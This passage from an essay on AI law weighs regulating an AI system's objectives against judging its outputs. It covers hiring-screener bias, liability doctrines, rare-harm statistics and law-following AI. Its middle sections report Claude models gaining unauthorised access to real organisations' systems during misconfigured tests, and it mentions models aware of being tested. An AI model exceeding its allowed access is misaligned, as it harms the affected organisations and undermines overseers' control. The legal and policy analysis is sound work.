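If a hiring screener is trained to predict promotions that were themselves unfair, examining its learned objective won't expose the fault, because the screener has accurately learned a bad target. Disclosing the target takes far less effort and reveals the fault immediately. For an ordinary hiring screener, disclosure and testing in real use would probably catch most problems.

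### The case against regulating an AI system's objective

Some lawyers think the law should not consider an AI system's aims. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that liability for things like defamation can depend on what a person intended. AI programs, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions the way people do. If the law required intent, a company could escape liability by giving the work to a program.

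Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the actual person's state of mind. They argue that the law usually considers state of mind in order to protect freedom. For example, someone who could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake might stop speaking about public figures. This reason does not apply to a program, because it has no freedom to protect and fear of a lawsuit does not stop it from speaking.

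Besides testing outputs, the law could hold the people behind an AI program responsible in three ways. A company would be liable for what the program does on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. It could also be liable for training or supervising the program carelessly. A company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. In general, replacing a person with software should not lower anyone's duty of care.

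This approach avoids many philosophical questions about an AI system's aims. An applicant who loses an interview because of a score suffers the same loss whether the screener selected for good salespeople, selected for familiar templates or had no real aim. Courts also don't have to verify what the system aims to do, which developers can't yet verify themselves.

A recent dispute shows how hard it would be to base liability on an AI's goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later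 walked back, to see such incidents as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. If liability depended on Claude's goals, a court would have to choose between those explanations, even though the affected organisations suffered the same intrusion under either.

One part of the proposal fits discrimination law badly. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Suppose an audit shows that the sales company's screener passes 20% of men and 12% of women. The disparity is now foreseeable, so the program would count as intending it. If courts then attributed that intention to the company, a disparate impact case would become one of deliberate discrimination, and the company would lose the chance to justify its screener. Ayres and Balkin apply their theory to defamation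 and copyright, not to hiring, and their duty of reasonable care would fit better.

### Rare and severe harms

The strongest reason to examine objectives as well as outputs is that some harms are too rare to measure and too serious to wait for. But unequal selection rates can be measured quickly and remedied afterwards. If the sales company gets 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women in a hiring season, the gap between 20% and 12% gives a *z* of about 4.9, so one season's data is enough to establish it. A court can then order the company to change the screener and pay people who should have got the job.

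Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the first system and 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, for the second. That outcome is only about 1.7 times as likely with the safer system, so it barely helps a regulator tell the two apart. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, but the regulator's aim is to prevent disasters.

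The search for the four Claude incidents illustrates how rare a serious event can be. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth turned up later in a group of transcripts the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them.

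Rules that apply only after harm occurs can also leave incidents unreported. According to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, did not require the break-in at Hugging Face to be reported. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly as involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation.

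Discrimination differs from rare, severe harms only in degree. A patient may die after a biased risk score excludes them from a care programme, and back pay does not restore a lost career. Many rejected applicants never find out that software was involved. Not every rare, severe harm comes from a faulty objective, either. The Claude incidents also required a badly configured test, and a check of the network settings might have prevented them regardless of the models' objectives.

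Lawyers have suggested two ways for the law to address an AI system's aims. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, because agents that can do an expert's computer work could also commit crimes that require the same expertise. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They rely partly on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own.

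A requirement to design AI agents to obey the law seems easier to enforce at present than a rule that depends on a model's intent, since a regulator can examine what developers did to make an agent comply. To decide whether a model intended something, a court would need the kind of evidence that Lindsey's team does not yet trust as a main safeguard.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ayres and Balkin want rules on design and training as well as use, and compare a harmful language model to a product with a defective design. In design-defect cases, courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and often ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available. A developer who could have reduced a model's awareness of being tested, but relied on the 0% result instead, might well have been careless by that standard. A court could reach this conclusion without deciding whether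 the model had intentions.

Liability rules and the *Code of Practice* differ over what should happen when an examination finds a worrying objective but no one has yet been harmed. A liability rule requires little until somebody sues. The *Code of Practice* requires the developer to stop, restrict or fix a model if its systemic risks are not acceptable, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.
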